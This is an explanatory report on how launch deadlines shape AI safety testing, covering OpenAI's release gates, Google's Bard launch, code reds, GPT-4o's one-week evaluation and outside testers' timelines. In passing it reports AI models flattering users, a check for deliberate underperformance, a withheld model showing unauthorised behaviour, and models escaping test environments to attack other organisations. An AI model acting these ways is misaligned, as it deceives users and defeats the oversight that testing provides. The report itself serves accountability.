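# What post-incident reviews show about deadline pressure in AI product launches

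## How AI products are launched and how failed launches are reviewed

AI companies release chatbots, image generators and updates to the models behind them many times a year. Because these products run on the company's own servers, a new version can reach millions of people within a day, and the company can withdraw it almost as quickly. Several companies have withdrawn a product or replaced it with an earlier version within hours, days or weeks of launch. Some of them then published a post-incident review, which explains what went wrong, why, and what will change. Engineers also call this a postmortem.

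A common explanation for such failures is schedule pressure, meaning pressure to meet a launch date that leads a company to shorten, skip or override a check on the product. This explanation is plausible but hard to prove. Proving it requires knowing which checks the company had planned and who could have stopped the release, and the person who later wrote up the failure may not have known about the deadline or had any reason to mention it.

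### From candidate model to rollback

OpenAI described its launch process in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post from that May, after it withdrew a ChatGPT update that had made the chatbot flatter its users. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests.

A launch starts with building a candidate model. Engineers take a base model that has already learned from a large body of data and train it further on examples of ideal answers. The model then writes responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal affects how the resulting model behaves. Teams often develop many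 small adjustments separately, test each one alone, and then merge them into a single model. They can't test the merged model, which is the one people will use, until the merge is done, so the most important tests come late in the schedule.

The next step is offline evaluation, which tests the model on prepared questions or tasks before real users see it. OpenAI's offline evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. Safety evaluations test whether a model gives dangerous answers, especially to users trying to cause harm, and OpenAI also tested how its models answered questions about suicide and health. The company checked whether releasing its most capable ("frontier") models could help someone mount a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. Frontier models and risky new products also went through red teaming, in which people inside and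 outside the company look for faults before release by trying to make the system misbehave. For big launches, OpenAI described this testing in a system card, a public report on a model's abilities, tests and risks.

Experienced staff also talked to the model in sessions OpenAI informally called "vibe checks", which were meant to catch what automated tests miss. If the model still looked promising, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of users who had the old one. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use.

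Once someone approves the launch, the company releases the model in stages and watches early usage and complaints. If something goes wrong, it can change the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, within hours. A slower option is a rollback, which replaces the released version with an earlier one. OpenAI's rollback of its April 2025 update took about a day because engineers had to keep the service stable.

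### Which checks could stop a launch

A release gate is a check that a product must pass before release, with someone empowered to block the release if it fails. Only some of OpenAI's checks were gates. OpenAI considered the results of the others when deciding whether to launch, but could go ahead even if those results were poor.

| Check | Standing in May 2025, on OpenAI's account |
|---|---|
| Safety evaluations, mostly for malicious use | Blocking |
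| Severe-risk checks on frontier models | Blocking, under a separate framework |
| Red teaming | Part of the safety evaluations; no stated rule on which findings stop a launch |
| Tests for hallucination (false statements presented as fact) and deception | Mostly tracked progress |
| Offline evaluations of ability, personality and usefulness | Informed the decision |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Informed the decision |
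| Small A/B test | Informed the decision |

In the same post, OpenAI promised to treat personality and other behavioural problems as launch-blocking, meaning they could stop a release until resolved. This implies that it had not treated them that way before.

OpenAI's separate *Preparedness Framework*, in its April 2025 version, barred the company from deploying a model above a "High" capability threshold until safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk. An internal Safety Advisory Group assessed the risk and recommended safeguards, but OpenAI's leadership could approve or reject its recommendations, with oversight from a board committee. Even in the strictest review, then, the executives who made the decision also ran the business.

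The formal checks before a launch cover a narrow range of harms. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, issued in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, covers severe risks, including a model's material contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model without further safeguards. A chatbot that insults people or an image generator that produces offensive pictures falls far below that threshold. For harmful manipulation, which is within the framework's scope, OpenAI considers monitoring after release more useful than testing before it. By November 2026, the company also applied separate controls before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's path into research, internal deployment among staff, and external deployment.

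Schedule pressure affects the two kinds of check differently. To get a product past a gate in time, someone has to shorten, move or waive the test, which may leave a record. When a check only informs the decision, decision-makers can overrule its findings even if it was run in full.

### Four kinds of review

A company's own reviewers are best placed to see what happened in a failed launch, because they can read the test results, internal messages and launch calendar, and can question anyone involved. Their reviews follow conventions that come from software outages. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter on how the company's reliability engineers learn from failure, defines a postmortem as a written record of an incident, its impact, the response, the root causes and the follow-up actions. The usual triggers include downtime, lost data and an engineer having to reverse a release. The chapter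 also says a postmortem must be "blameless", meaning that the writer assumes everyone meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had, and looks for faults in systems and processes. Google reasons that people who fear punishment will hide problems.

The rule against blaming individuals probably does make engineers more candid. But it also makes the role of deadlines easier to overlook, because a launch date is a particular person's decision, often a senior person's. A writer who looks only at systems can record that a test was missing without asking who decided not to wait for it. A blameless review can examine the schedule as one of the systems involved, but the method doesn't require this.

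Google wrote its rules for internal documents, but customers, investors and lawyers also read published reviews. A frank review can win back trust. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog entry that borrows OpenAI's title, the independent developer Simon Willison (2025) called the company's first post on the April update "relatively thin" and welcomed the longer one as reminiscent of "a good outage postmortem". A frank review also gives critics evidence. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode quotes OpenAI's admission that it had no launch test for sycophancy, and uses it to argue that the company released the update prematurely. An admission deserves a good deal of weight because it can hurt the company that makes it, while silence about a deadline deserves much less because the company chose what the review would cover and whether to write one. In its 2026 framework,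 OpenAI commits to finding the root cause of a safety incident, but says only that it may conduct a retrospective "if needed".

How much outside investigators can see depends on the access they are given. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which examined the loss of the space shuttle, had extensive access and could compare internal briefing slides with staff testimony. Senior managers denied undue pressure over a launch date, but the workforce reported it, and the board sided with the workforce in its *Report Volume I* (2003).

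Outside reviewers at AI companies have had to negotiate for less access. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its safety work from inside. They will assess tests and safeguards rather than investigate a failed launch, but their terms suggest what an investigator might get. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the nonprofit research lab Transluce, lists the terms. Transluce's staff get six weeks on site, with access to selected evaluations, many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and a handful of models. OpenAI approves each staff member, decides on any request for more access, and may ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's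 board receives the full findings. Transluce takes no payment and will report which requests OpenAI declined.

Under these terms, assessors could find a weak test but are much less likely to find an argument about a launch date. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that it expects to deepen the access over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list. An outside reviewer's main asset is a reputation for independence, which a soft report would damage, but the reviewer also needs the company's consent to return. Transluce hopes for broader access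 in early 2027, but it and OpenAI have not yet settled the terms.

Courts and regulators can compel a company to hand over documents and can question people under oath, so they have the best chance of finding direct evidence of deadline pressure, such as a message asking for another week. But they are slow, and they consider a deadline only if it bears on the legal question before them, such as whether a product was defective or a company misled consumers. The complaint that opens a lawsuit gives only the plaintiff's allegations. Plaintiffs have an incentive to show haste and defendants to show care, and a settlement can end the case before a judge or jury has weighed the allegations. Regulators have a different stake, because a finding of negligence can justify their powers but also raise the question of why they did not act sooner.

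**Reporting from staff and documents.** Journalists cannot compel people to talk or hand over documents, so they rely on what current and former employees choose to tell or leak, often within weeks of the event. These accounts may include discussions of launch dates that the company leaves out of its own account. Sources risk losing their jobs or being sued. Some are motivated by conscience and others by a grievance, and many know only about their part of the launch. News outlets have an incentive to publish striking stories, though having to issue a correction hurts them. Reports are more credible when several people with separate knowledge agree, when the reporter has seen documents, and when the company's reply is included.

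### Signs of schedule pressure

Researchers who study ordinary software projects can sometimes measure schedule pressure directly. Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues (2019), in *Time Pressure in Software Engineering*, reviewed 102 papers and found several measures in use. One takes the time a team estimates it needs, subtracts the time it has agreed with the customer, and divides the result by the estimate:

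pressure = (estimated time − agreed time) / estimated time

A team that needs ten weeks and gets seven is under a pressure of 0.3, the fraction of the needed time it lacks. Outsiders rarely know either number for an AI launch, and the team may have adjusted its estimate to fit the deadline. At one company covered by the review, some engineers admitted that estimating had turned into guessing what managers and the customer wanted to hear.

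Without such figures, the evidence has to come from what people did. Three signs point to schedule pressure:

- The company fixed the date before the test results existed.
- The company shortened or dropped a planned check.
- Someone asked for more time, and managers refused because of the date.

An early launch date alone is weak evidence of harmful deadline pressure. Companies need dates to book events and brief partners, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board remarked that aggressive schedules are often the mark of a healthy institution. The important question is whether the company could move the date once test results came in. One theoretical paper on software development even recommends aggressive deadlines, provided that teams are allowed to miss them.

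A shortened or missing check is better evidence of deadline pressure, provided there was a plan to compare it with. If nobody thought to test for a fault, the team may have lacked foresight, and an extra month might not have helped. Where there was a plan, software research gives good reason to look at its final stages. Kuutila and colleagues found that the effects of time pressure show up most often in quality assurance, the last step before release. In one model from their review, built from interviews, programmers under pressure work harder but start to skip code reviews, some testing and documentation. Most of the better studies report higher productivity and lower quality, a combination that can look like success until the faults appear. All this research predates the current generation of AI products, so it is a fair guide to which steps teams shorten or skip, but a weaker guide to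 how often they do so.

A refused request links the date to the decision more directly than either of the other signs. It is also the hardest sign to find, since it may survive only in a chat message or someone's memory. Finding no refused request proves little, because people who expect to be refused may never ask.

Growth pressure, unlike schedule pressure, is pressure to raise use or revenue, and it can override a check even when no deadline is at stake. Imagining the launch a month later helps distinguish the two. Under schedule pressure, the extra month gives the company time to run the missing test or lets the worried engineer look. Under growth pressure, it may change nothing. If a company launches a model because users in the A/B test liked it, despite its own testers' doubts, those users will still like it a month later and the company will still overrule the testers.

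Kuutila and colleagues describe an ethnography of an internet start-up that grew from four students to a $125 million company and then went bankrupt, all within 19 months. Fast decisions brought growth, which seemed to require even faster decisions. Eventually the people in charge dismissed valid objections because they had come to value deciding quickly over deciding well. The managers had created much of the urgency themselves, having resolved to "light a fire under the company".

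## How competitors' announcements set launch dates

Executives at AI companies often set launch dates in response to a rival's release. The best-documented case is Bard, the chatbot that Google built to compete with OpenAI's ChatGPT and later renamed Gemini.

### Google's 100 days

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022. Google's research had made much of the technology possible, but the company had been wary of releasing it to consumers. By December, Google's leaders had declared a "code red", an internal emergency in which staff drop other work to concentrate on one goal. Sissie Hsiao, who led the Bard team, later told Wired that Google gave the team 100 days to build a competitor. She described the company's goal as "quality over speed, but fast". Wired's March 2025 reconstruction drew on interviews with Hsiao and more than 50 current and former employees, according to Quartz.

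Google can't have based the 100-day deadline on test results, because the team hadn't built the product yet. Setting a date before there are any results is one of the signs of schedule pressure, and here the evidence comes from a senior manager speaking on the record.

Google's responsible innovation team, about a dozen people who would normally spend months testing an AI system, had to review Bard. *Here's the controversial origin story of Gemini, complete with lots of racism* (2025), Android Authority's article on Wired's findings, reports that Google pushed for a shorter review. The reviewers worked evenings and weekends but could not keep up with the new models and features. These changes probably made the short schedule worse than it looked, since a finding about one version might not apply to the next. Former employees said the company overruled people who raised flags to delay the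 launch.

About 80,000 people helped test Bard, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asked employees to spend a few hours on it shortly before the public launch, according to HR Reporter's *Google workers question ethics of Bard chatbot*. Testers found many problems. One former employee said early prototypes described anyone with an Indian name as a Bollywood actor. Another tester reported that Bard's instructions for landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash.

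The plane example comes from a Bloomberg investigation, which ran in Insurance Journal as *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) and drew on internal documents and 18 current and former workers. Bloomberg found that in February 2023 an employee wrote in an internal message group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the note, and many agreed that Bard got simple facts wrong, but the message group had no power to stop the launch. Google had greatly expanded testing that could only inform the decision, while cutting short the review most likely to delay the launch.

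According to the same investigation, Google scored its products in several categories to decide whether they were ready for the public. In December 2022 Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told the responsible innovation group that some compromises might be necessary to speed up releases. Engineers would still have to reach 100% in areas such as child safety, but 80 or 85% might be enough on "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias. This was about three months before Bard opened to the public, so Google was considering a lower standard before anyone knew how the finished product would score.

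People familiar with the matter said that in March, members of Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation stating that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm, and that Gennai overruled it. Gennai replied that the decision was not hers alone. She said she had added risks to the reviewers' list and sent the analysis to senior product, research and business leaders, who approved a "limited experimental launch" with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Google later told Wired that "no teams that had a role in green-lighting or blocking a launch" had recommended against it.

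Google's reply and the reviewers' account could both be true. If the reviewers only gave advice, they had no role in "blocking" a launch in Google's sense. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of Google's products were almost entirely voluntary, except for the cloud business and work on sensitive subjects such as biometrics and children. The analysis Gennai passed to her superiors may also have listed the risks but omitted the reviewers' conclusion that Bard should wait. In either case, the decision-makers could have launched Bard without formally overriding anyone.

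Bloomberg and Wired reported the overruling two years apart, which strengthens the evidence, though some of the same people may have spoken to both. Some Google employees disagreed with the critics, telling Bloomberg that the safety checks had been sufficient and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Google seems never to have published a post-incident review of the launch, so its account comes mostly from replies to reporters.

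### A day before Microsoft

Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, about six weeks before the public could use it. Pichai's blog post called it an "experimental conversational A.I. service", Fortune (2023) reported that day. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, had planned to unveil a version of Bing that used ChatGPT's technology on 7 February, according to Search Engine Land's *Why a Google search revolution never happened*.

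ChatGPT came out in late November, so Google's 100 days could not have run out before early March. Something other than the team's own deadline must therefore have set the announcement date. Microsoft's event is the obvious candidate, but this is an inference from the timing and Google has not confirmed it.

The announcement led to an embarrassing error before the public could use Bard. In Google's advertisement, Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken years earlier. According to Wired, executives, lawyers and publicists had all approved the material. Hsiao called the error "an innocent mistake". Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by about 9%.

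The deadline is a weak explanation for this error. Checking one sentence about a telescope takes a few minutes, and several groups of people had already looked at it. They may each have been checking for something else, such as legal risk or tone. If so, another week with the same readers might not have caught the error. The timing may still have made the mistake more expensive, because investors were comparing Google with Microsoft that week.

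Google recovered. By December 2023 Gemini was ahead of ChatGPT on most industry benchmarks, and by late 2025 the Gemini app had 650 million monthly users. An executive could reasonably conclude that an embarrassing launch does less harm than a late one, which makes it harder for a reviewer to argue for delay the next time a rival announces something.

### OpenAI's code red

In late 2025 the roles were reversed. Google released Gemini 3 in November, and it topped several public rankings. ChatGPT still had more than 800 million weekly users, but visits to its website fell in November, the second monthly decline of 2025, while Gemini's rose. OpenAI also had to pay for $1.4 trillion worth of deals, according to Keegan's *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

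OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a code red in a memo to staff at the start of December. He postponed work on advertising, shopping and agents so that more people could work on ChatGPT. Fortune (2025) reported that he also promised a new reasoning model for the following week and said it beat Gemini 3 in internal evaluations. The model, GPT-5.2, came out on December 11. According to Sun (2025), citing The Verge, OpenAI had planned to release it later in the month but moved the date up to the 9th.

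Fidji Simo, who then ran OpenAI's applications business, denied that the GPT-5.2 release was rushed. She told reporters that the code red had helped with the model but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". She said OpenAI had been building the model for many months and outside companies had been testing it for several weeks. Kahn (2025) pointed out in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* that this would mean the company had completed the model before the code red.

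Simo's account and The Verge's could both be true, because a company can spend months building a model and then bring the release forward by a week or two in response to a competitor. If it had planned to spend those last days polishing the product and briefing customers, the earlier release probably had little effect on users. Losing time meant for safety testing would be more serious, but the public evidence doesn't show whether that happened. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* describes the safety approach for GPT-5.2 as "largely the same" as for the two previous models. Reusing an approach makes sense for a modest update and could save time without dropping any test, but the description doesn't show how long the tests ran or whether anyone had wanted to run more.

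IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Rushes GPT-5.2 to Market After 'Code Red'* (2025) reports that some workers "apparently wished to postpone the release" to develop the model further, but it names no source for this. Wanting to improve a model is different from wanting to finish a safety check, so the episode is much weaker evidence of harmful deadline pressure than the accounts of Bard.

That month OpenAI also delayed an "adult mode" it had promised for December to the first quarter of 2026. It was still working on a way to identify teenagers without misclassifying adults, Axios reported in *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025). So a safety problem could still delay a product during a code red, at least when the product was not OpenAI's answer to Gemini.

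On the day GPT-5.2 came out, Altman told CNBC that Gemini 3 had affected OpenAI's figures less than the company had expected. Executives have to set a launch date in the first days after a rival's release, when they know least about how many customers they will lose. If they tend to overestimate the threat, as Altman did here, they will tend to set launch dates earlier than the business needs.

OpenAI had declared code reds before the one in December, chief research officer Mark Chen said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025). Earlier ones responded to DeepSeek and to Anthropic's Claude, according to *Inside OpenAI’s fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025), which quotes Altman as saying, "You just don't let any competitor get oxygen." OpenAI had also launched GPT-4o in May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer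 conference. The December code red was due to last eight weeks and end with a second big product update in late January, so a single competing release had given OpenAI's staff two dates to meet.

### Shorter gaps between releases

According to Hall's *Next ChatGPT upgrade imminent following ‘code red’ declaration*, OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and GPT-5.1 on 12 November, 97 days later. GPT-5.2 followed after another 29 days. A year later, Google was releasing models even more often. The testing firm Artificial Analysis counted Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November 2026, as Google's fourth model in seven weeks.

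It is tempting to conclude that each model now gets a few weeks of testing at most, but the gap between releases doesn't measure that. Companies work on several models at once, as Simo told Axios. If every model goes through the same amount of testing, then

models in testing at once = weeks of testing per model / weeks between releases

Suppose a company tests each model for eight weeks. If it releases one every 16 weeks, its testers are busy half the time. If it releases one every two weeks, they have four models to test at once. The company can then hire more testers, automate more of the work, or give each model less attention. Only the last option weakens the testing, and outsiders can't tell from the release dates which the company chose.

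In July 2026, Gizmodo quoted Chen as saying that "release cycles have come down greatly" and that OpenAI had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". The company was reorganising its safety teams at the time, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving. The admission is useful because Chen is the executive in charge of research and he links the pace of releases to the difficulty of safety work. But he did not say that OpenAI had cut any test, and Gizmodo noted that there was no direct evidence of the company trimming safety procedures to ship faster.

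The reorganisation put safety staff under a research executive, Mia Glaese. Chen wanted them to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Earlier involvement might help with short release cycles, because a problem found early in training is less likely to threaten a launch date. Critics replied that a safety team inside the research department has less power to delay a product. A team that helps shape a model from the start may prevent more faults but also find it harder to object to a release its own managers want.

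More direct evidence about deadlines came out that September in The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to the Times, whose reporters saw the messages. Executives told them that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. Months later, OpenAI models escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations. OpenAI has said that it is committed to safety and acts promptly when people report problems.

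In this case, a planned release affected how the company ran its tests, before there was any product to withdraw. The report comes close to documenting a refused request, which is usually hard to find, because employees raised a specific concern and executives cited the schedule in reply. It does not prove that closer monitoring would have prevented the escape, or that a competitor had set the schedule, although OpenAI was plainly trying to keep up with others.

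The day before that report appeared, OpenAI announced that it was holding back its GPT-6.1 Astra model. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI was worried about unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, who had taken over as head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar", as Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The company could clearly move a date when its researchers objected. But it did so under unusual public pressure, a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, so the delay is weak evidence of what it would do under less pressure.

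Frequent releases might make it easier to delay a feature. If the next model is due in two weeks, a team that finds a fault can hold the feature back until then and lose little, whereas with two launches a year it would have to wait six months. This depends on managers treating the next release as a real alternative, and a competitor's announcement in the meantime could take that option away.

### Releasing early to find faults

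Some people at Google thought the public should get new AI products as soon as possible, because feedback would improve them faster. In remarks to the Financial Times quoted by Dataconomy, Chen made a similar case for OpenAI, arguing that putting research into use strengthens it by "speeding up feedback, learning cycles, and rigor". If they are right, a company that launches earlier because of a competitor may also find faults sooner.

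The argument is strongest for rare faults. If a fault appears with probability p in each conversation, the chance of seeing it at least once in n conversations is

chance = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A team that runs 10,000 test conversations has about a 10% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations. A million conversations with the public would produce it about ten times. No realistic extension of the testing period would match that volume, so a month's delay may do little to catch faults this rare.

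Someone still has to notice the fault and report it. Users can spot a wrong date or an insult, but they may not recognise bad medical advice, and they have little reason to complain about a chatbot that flatters them.

Bard's main faults were common enough that Google's employees found them before the launch. They included false answers, dangerous advice and crude stereotypes. The company needed time to fix these faults, or a decision to wait, rather than help from the public in discovering them. The wish to learn from users also doesn't explain why Google announced Bard the day before Microsoft's event.

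A company can get much of the benefit of early release by starting with a small group. OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 to selected customers several weeks before launch, including the legal start-up Harvey, the note-taking company Notion and the video-call company Zoom. Such firms are well placed to find out whether a model writes reliable code or handles long documents, but they are less likely to discover how it answers a distressed teenager. The choice of early users therefore limits which faults they can find.

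Google called Bard an "experiment", which fits this approach in principle, since Gennai and the senior leaders had agreed on a limited launch with safeguards. But employees told Bloomberg that leaders also thought the word would make the public more forgiving. The label is useful only if the company restricts who can use the product and changes it in response to what those users find.

The code red had benefits inside Google. Before it, one former employee said, engineers struggled to get access to the company's most advanced models and often tested ideas on other companies' systems instead. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager who had worked on Google's chatbots, saw "some positive changes" from the competition. Giving more staff access to a model can help a company find faults sooner, without a public launch.

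Learning from users also takes time. A fault may appear only after weeks of ordinary use, and engineers then have to trace its cause and retrain the model. If a company releases a new model every two weeks and a fault takes three weeks to appear, the next model will already be out, possibly with the same fault.

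## How safety testing is shortened to meet a date

The most important tests of a model come late in the schedule, so if engineering runs late and the launch date doesn't change, testers have less time. The best-documented case is GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched on 13 May 2024.

### One week of tests for GPT-4o

In 2023 OpenAI promised the White House that it would test new models rigorously. It then set up a preparedness team and a testing protocol for catastrophic risks, meaning events that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or kill or severely harm many people. GPT-4o was the first big chance to use the protocol, and the Washington Post reported on the testing in July 2024.

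Three people familiar with the matter told the Post that some members of OpenAI's safety team felt pressure to speed through the tests because the company's leaders had set a launch date in May. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before testing began, and the testers then fitted the evaluations into one week, despite complaints from employees.

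A representative of the preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, gave the Post a fuller account. He realised in April that time would be tight and spoke to company leaders, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. They agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would instead launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A few weeks before the launch, the team began dry runs so that it could start "the moment we have the model". It booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to analyse the results.

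These preparations make the single week of testing look more adequate. Testers can prepare a test before the model exists, as OpenAI's team did, but they then have to run it, interpret the results and respond to them. The deadline harmed these later steps more. The advisory group had less time to interpret the results, and the team had a fallback plan instead of time to fix whatever the tests found.

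Under the plan, test results could also change which model OpenAI launched, but apparently not when. This arrangement is sensible when results are clearly good or clearly bad. It is less useful when they are ambiguous, because testers would normally run more tests and there was no time to do so.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said the company had tested the model extensively, both internally and externally, and had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. The preparedness representative said one week was enough to complete the tests but conceded that the timing had been "squeezed". He recalled the team saying afterwards, "Let's not do it again." Held promised more time in future.

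The two sides agree on most of the facts but disagree about whether they amount to a failure. The employees who complained expected GPT-4o to pass, but objected that OpenAI was treating its new protocol as an afterthought. The representative's admission is stronger evidence than the party, which the company could have cancelled. He was defending the tests, yet he said that the company was "rethinking our whole way of doing it".

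OpenAI may have tested products this way before GPT-4o. William Saunders, a former research engineer at the company, said in a podcast interview that he had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. He had left that February, before the GPT-4o tests, so he must have been describing earlier products.

The single week covered only the catastrophic-risk evaluations. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, quoted in miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the company's red teamers worked from early March to late June 2024, so they had about ten weeks with various versions of the model before the launch and continued for about six weeks after it. Some of the later work probably concerned the features that OpenAI had held back.

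### What the lawsuits allege about the date

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI and Altman that August. They blame GPT-4o for his death and allege that OpenAI rushed the model out. According to their account, summarised in Daily Citizen's *AI Company Rushed Safety Testing, Contributed to Teen’s Death, Parents Allege*, OpenAI had scheduled the release for late 2024, but Altman brought it forward to 13 May when he learned that Google would present a new version of Gemini on the 14th. The new deadline "made proper safety testing impossible", according to the complaint, quoted in the Los Angeles Times (2025). The Raines also allege that Altman personally overruled safety staff who demanded more time for red teaming, according to Hendrix (2025), in *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*.

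If a court confirmed these claims, the GPT-4o launch would have all three signs of schedule pressure: a date set before the test results were in, a shortened safety check and a refused request for more time. The Post had reported the first two. The original date and Altman's refusal are new and remain allegations, but they fit the Post's account reasonably well. The preparedness representative was already worried about the timing in April, so if Altman did bring the launch forward, he had probably done so by then.

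Seven more families sued OpenAI in November 2025, and TechCrunch (2025) reported that they too accused the company of rushing its safety tests to beat Gemini. Two Tech Justice Law Project complaints from June 2026, *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* and *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint*, allege that Altman overruled the safety team and that OpenAI compressed "months of safety testing into a single week".

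The number of lawsuits adds little to the evidence, because both June complaints quote the Post's anonymous source on the party, and a Tech Justice Law Project press release about similar suits relies on the preparedness team's word "squeezed". The claim about months of testing also goes further than the Post, which reported that the tests took a week. "Squeezed" implies that the team would have liked longer, but neither detail establishes that OpenAI had planned to spend months on the tests. Internal calendars and messages could show whether it had, if the plaintiffs obtain them.

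Even if the plaintiffs are right about the date, they still have to connect it to the harm. The tests that OpenAI squeezed into a week were about catastrophes such as bioweapons. More time on those tests would not have revealed how GPT-4o treated a suicidal teenager, or its tendency to flatter users, which became so severe after an April 2025 update that OpenAI withdrew the update. Extra weeks of red teaming might have helped if the red teamers had held long conversations about suicide.

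### From six months to a few days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing time from months to days, citing eight people who worked for the company or tested its models from outside. In *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025), a ZDNET article that the security firm Jikguard reposted, they recall having six months to test GPT-4 before its release in 2023. Some had less than a week to test o3, a reasoning model due out the following week. "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important," said one person testing o3.

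Testers found some of GPT-4's worrying capabilities only after two months, so a one-week test would have missed them. Testers might find the same capabilities faster today because they know what to look for and have tools for finding it, but that helps only with dangers they already know about.

Using GPT-4 as the baseline may also exaggerate the drop in testing time, since it is a single early model. Most of the drop happened before o3. The research nonprofit METR had worked on o1-preview for six days when OpenAI released it in September 2024, according to miclchen.

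Besides cutting the number of days for testing, a company can save time by running certain tests on fewer models. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises one such case, described by the FT's sources. OpenAI had committed to building specially trained versions of its models to see how much they could help someone misuse biology, which requires custom data and outside experts, but it had done this only for older, less capable models. Its safety report on o3-mini, for example, gave a result of this kind for GPT-4o and none for newer models. OpenAI replied that no rule requires such tests and that it documents its methods openly.

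The sources also said OpenAI tested checkpoints, versions of a model saved during training, while the model continued to change. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI said the checkpoints were almost identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems at the time, said the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness.

OpenAI's system card for o3 and the smaller o4-mini partly confirms the complaint about checkpoints. METR spent 15 days evaluating "earlier checkpoints" of both models. But OpenAI also gave its outside assessors the final launch candidates, so they were not limited to older versions. The 15 days also show that at least one outside assessor had more than a week, although METR spent that time on versions that OpenAI did not release.

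Testing an earlier version of a model can be a reasonable way to meet a deadline, because testers can start sooner, find the main problems and then check whether the final model behaves the same way. But the deadline may shorten that last check too. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025, gives an unusually precise timeline. METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November and another on the 7th. On the 11th, OpenAI told METR to treat the second one as final. The next day, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected this checkpoint and that METR should ideally run its evaluations again. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on the 14th.

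METR describes the evaluation as taking two weeks, but it had only two days between learning of the bug and sharing its draft. It did repeat the work, collecting the results for the final model after the warning. It also read 81 transcripts of the model's reasoning and found no sign that the model was deliberately underperforming, but it called this sample "very limited" and said it hoped to read the reasoning from all its main tests in future. METR did not blame the schedule for the small sample, though a two-week evaluation with a restart near the end leaves little time for extra work.

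### How long outside testers get

Companies don't usually publish how long their own staff test a model, so the best figures come from outsiders. miclchen used an AI model to compile many of them from system cards and testers' reports, and checked some entries by hand. The table combines that list with METR's calendar and OpenAI's o3 system card. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced models, and SecureBio specialises in biological risks.

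| Model and release | Outside tester | Stated time before release |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, on an earlier checkpoint |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days, on earlier checkpoints |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | About a week, on an early version |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 10 days from first access to draft report |
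| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days, on two checkpoints |

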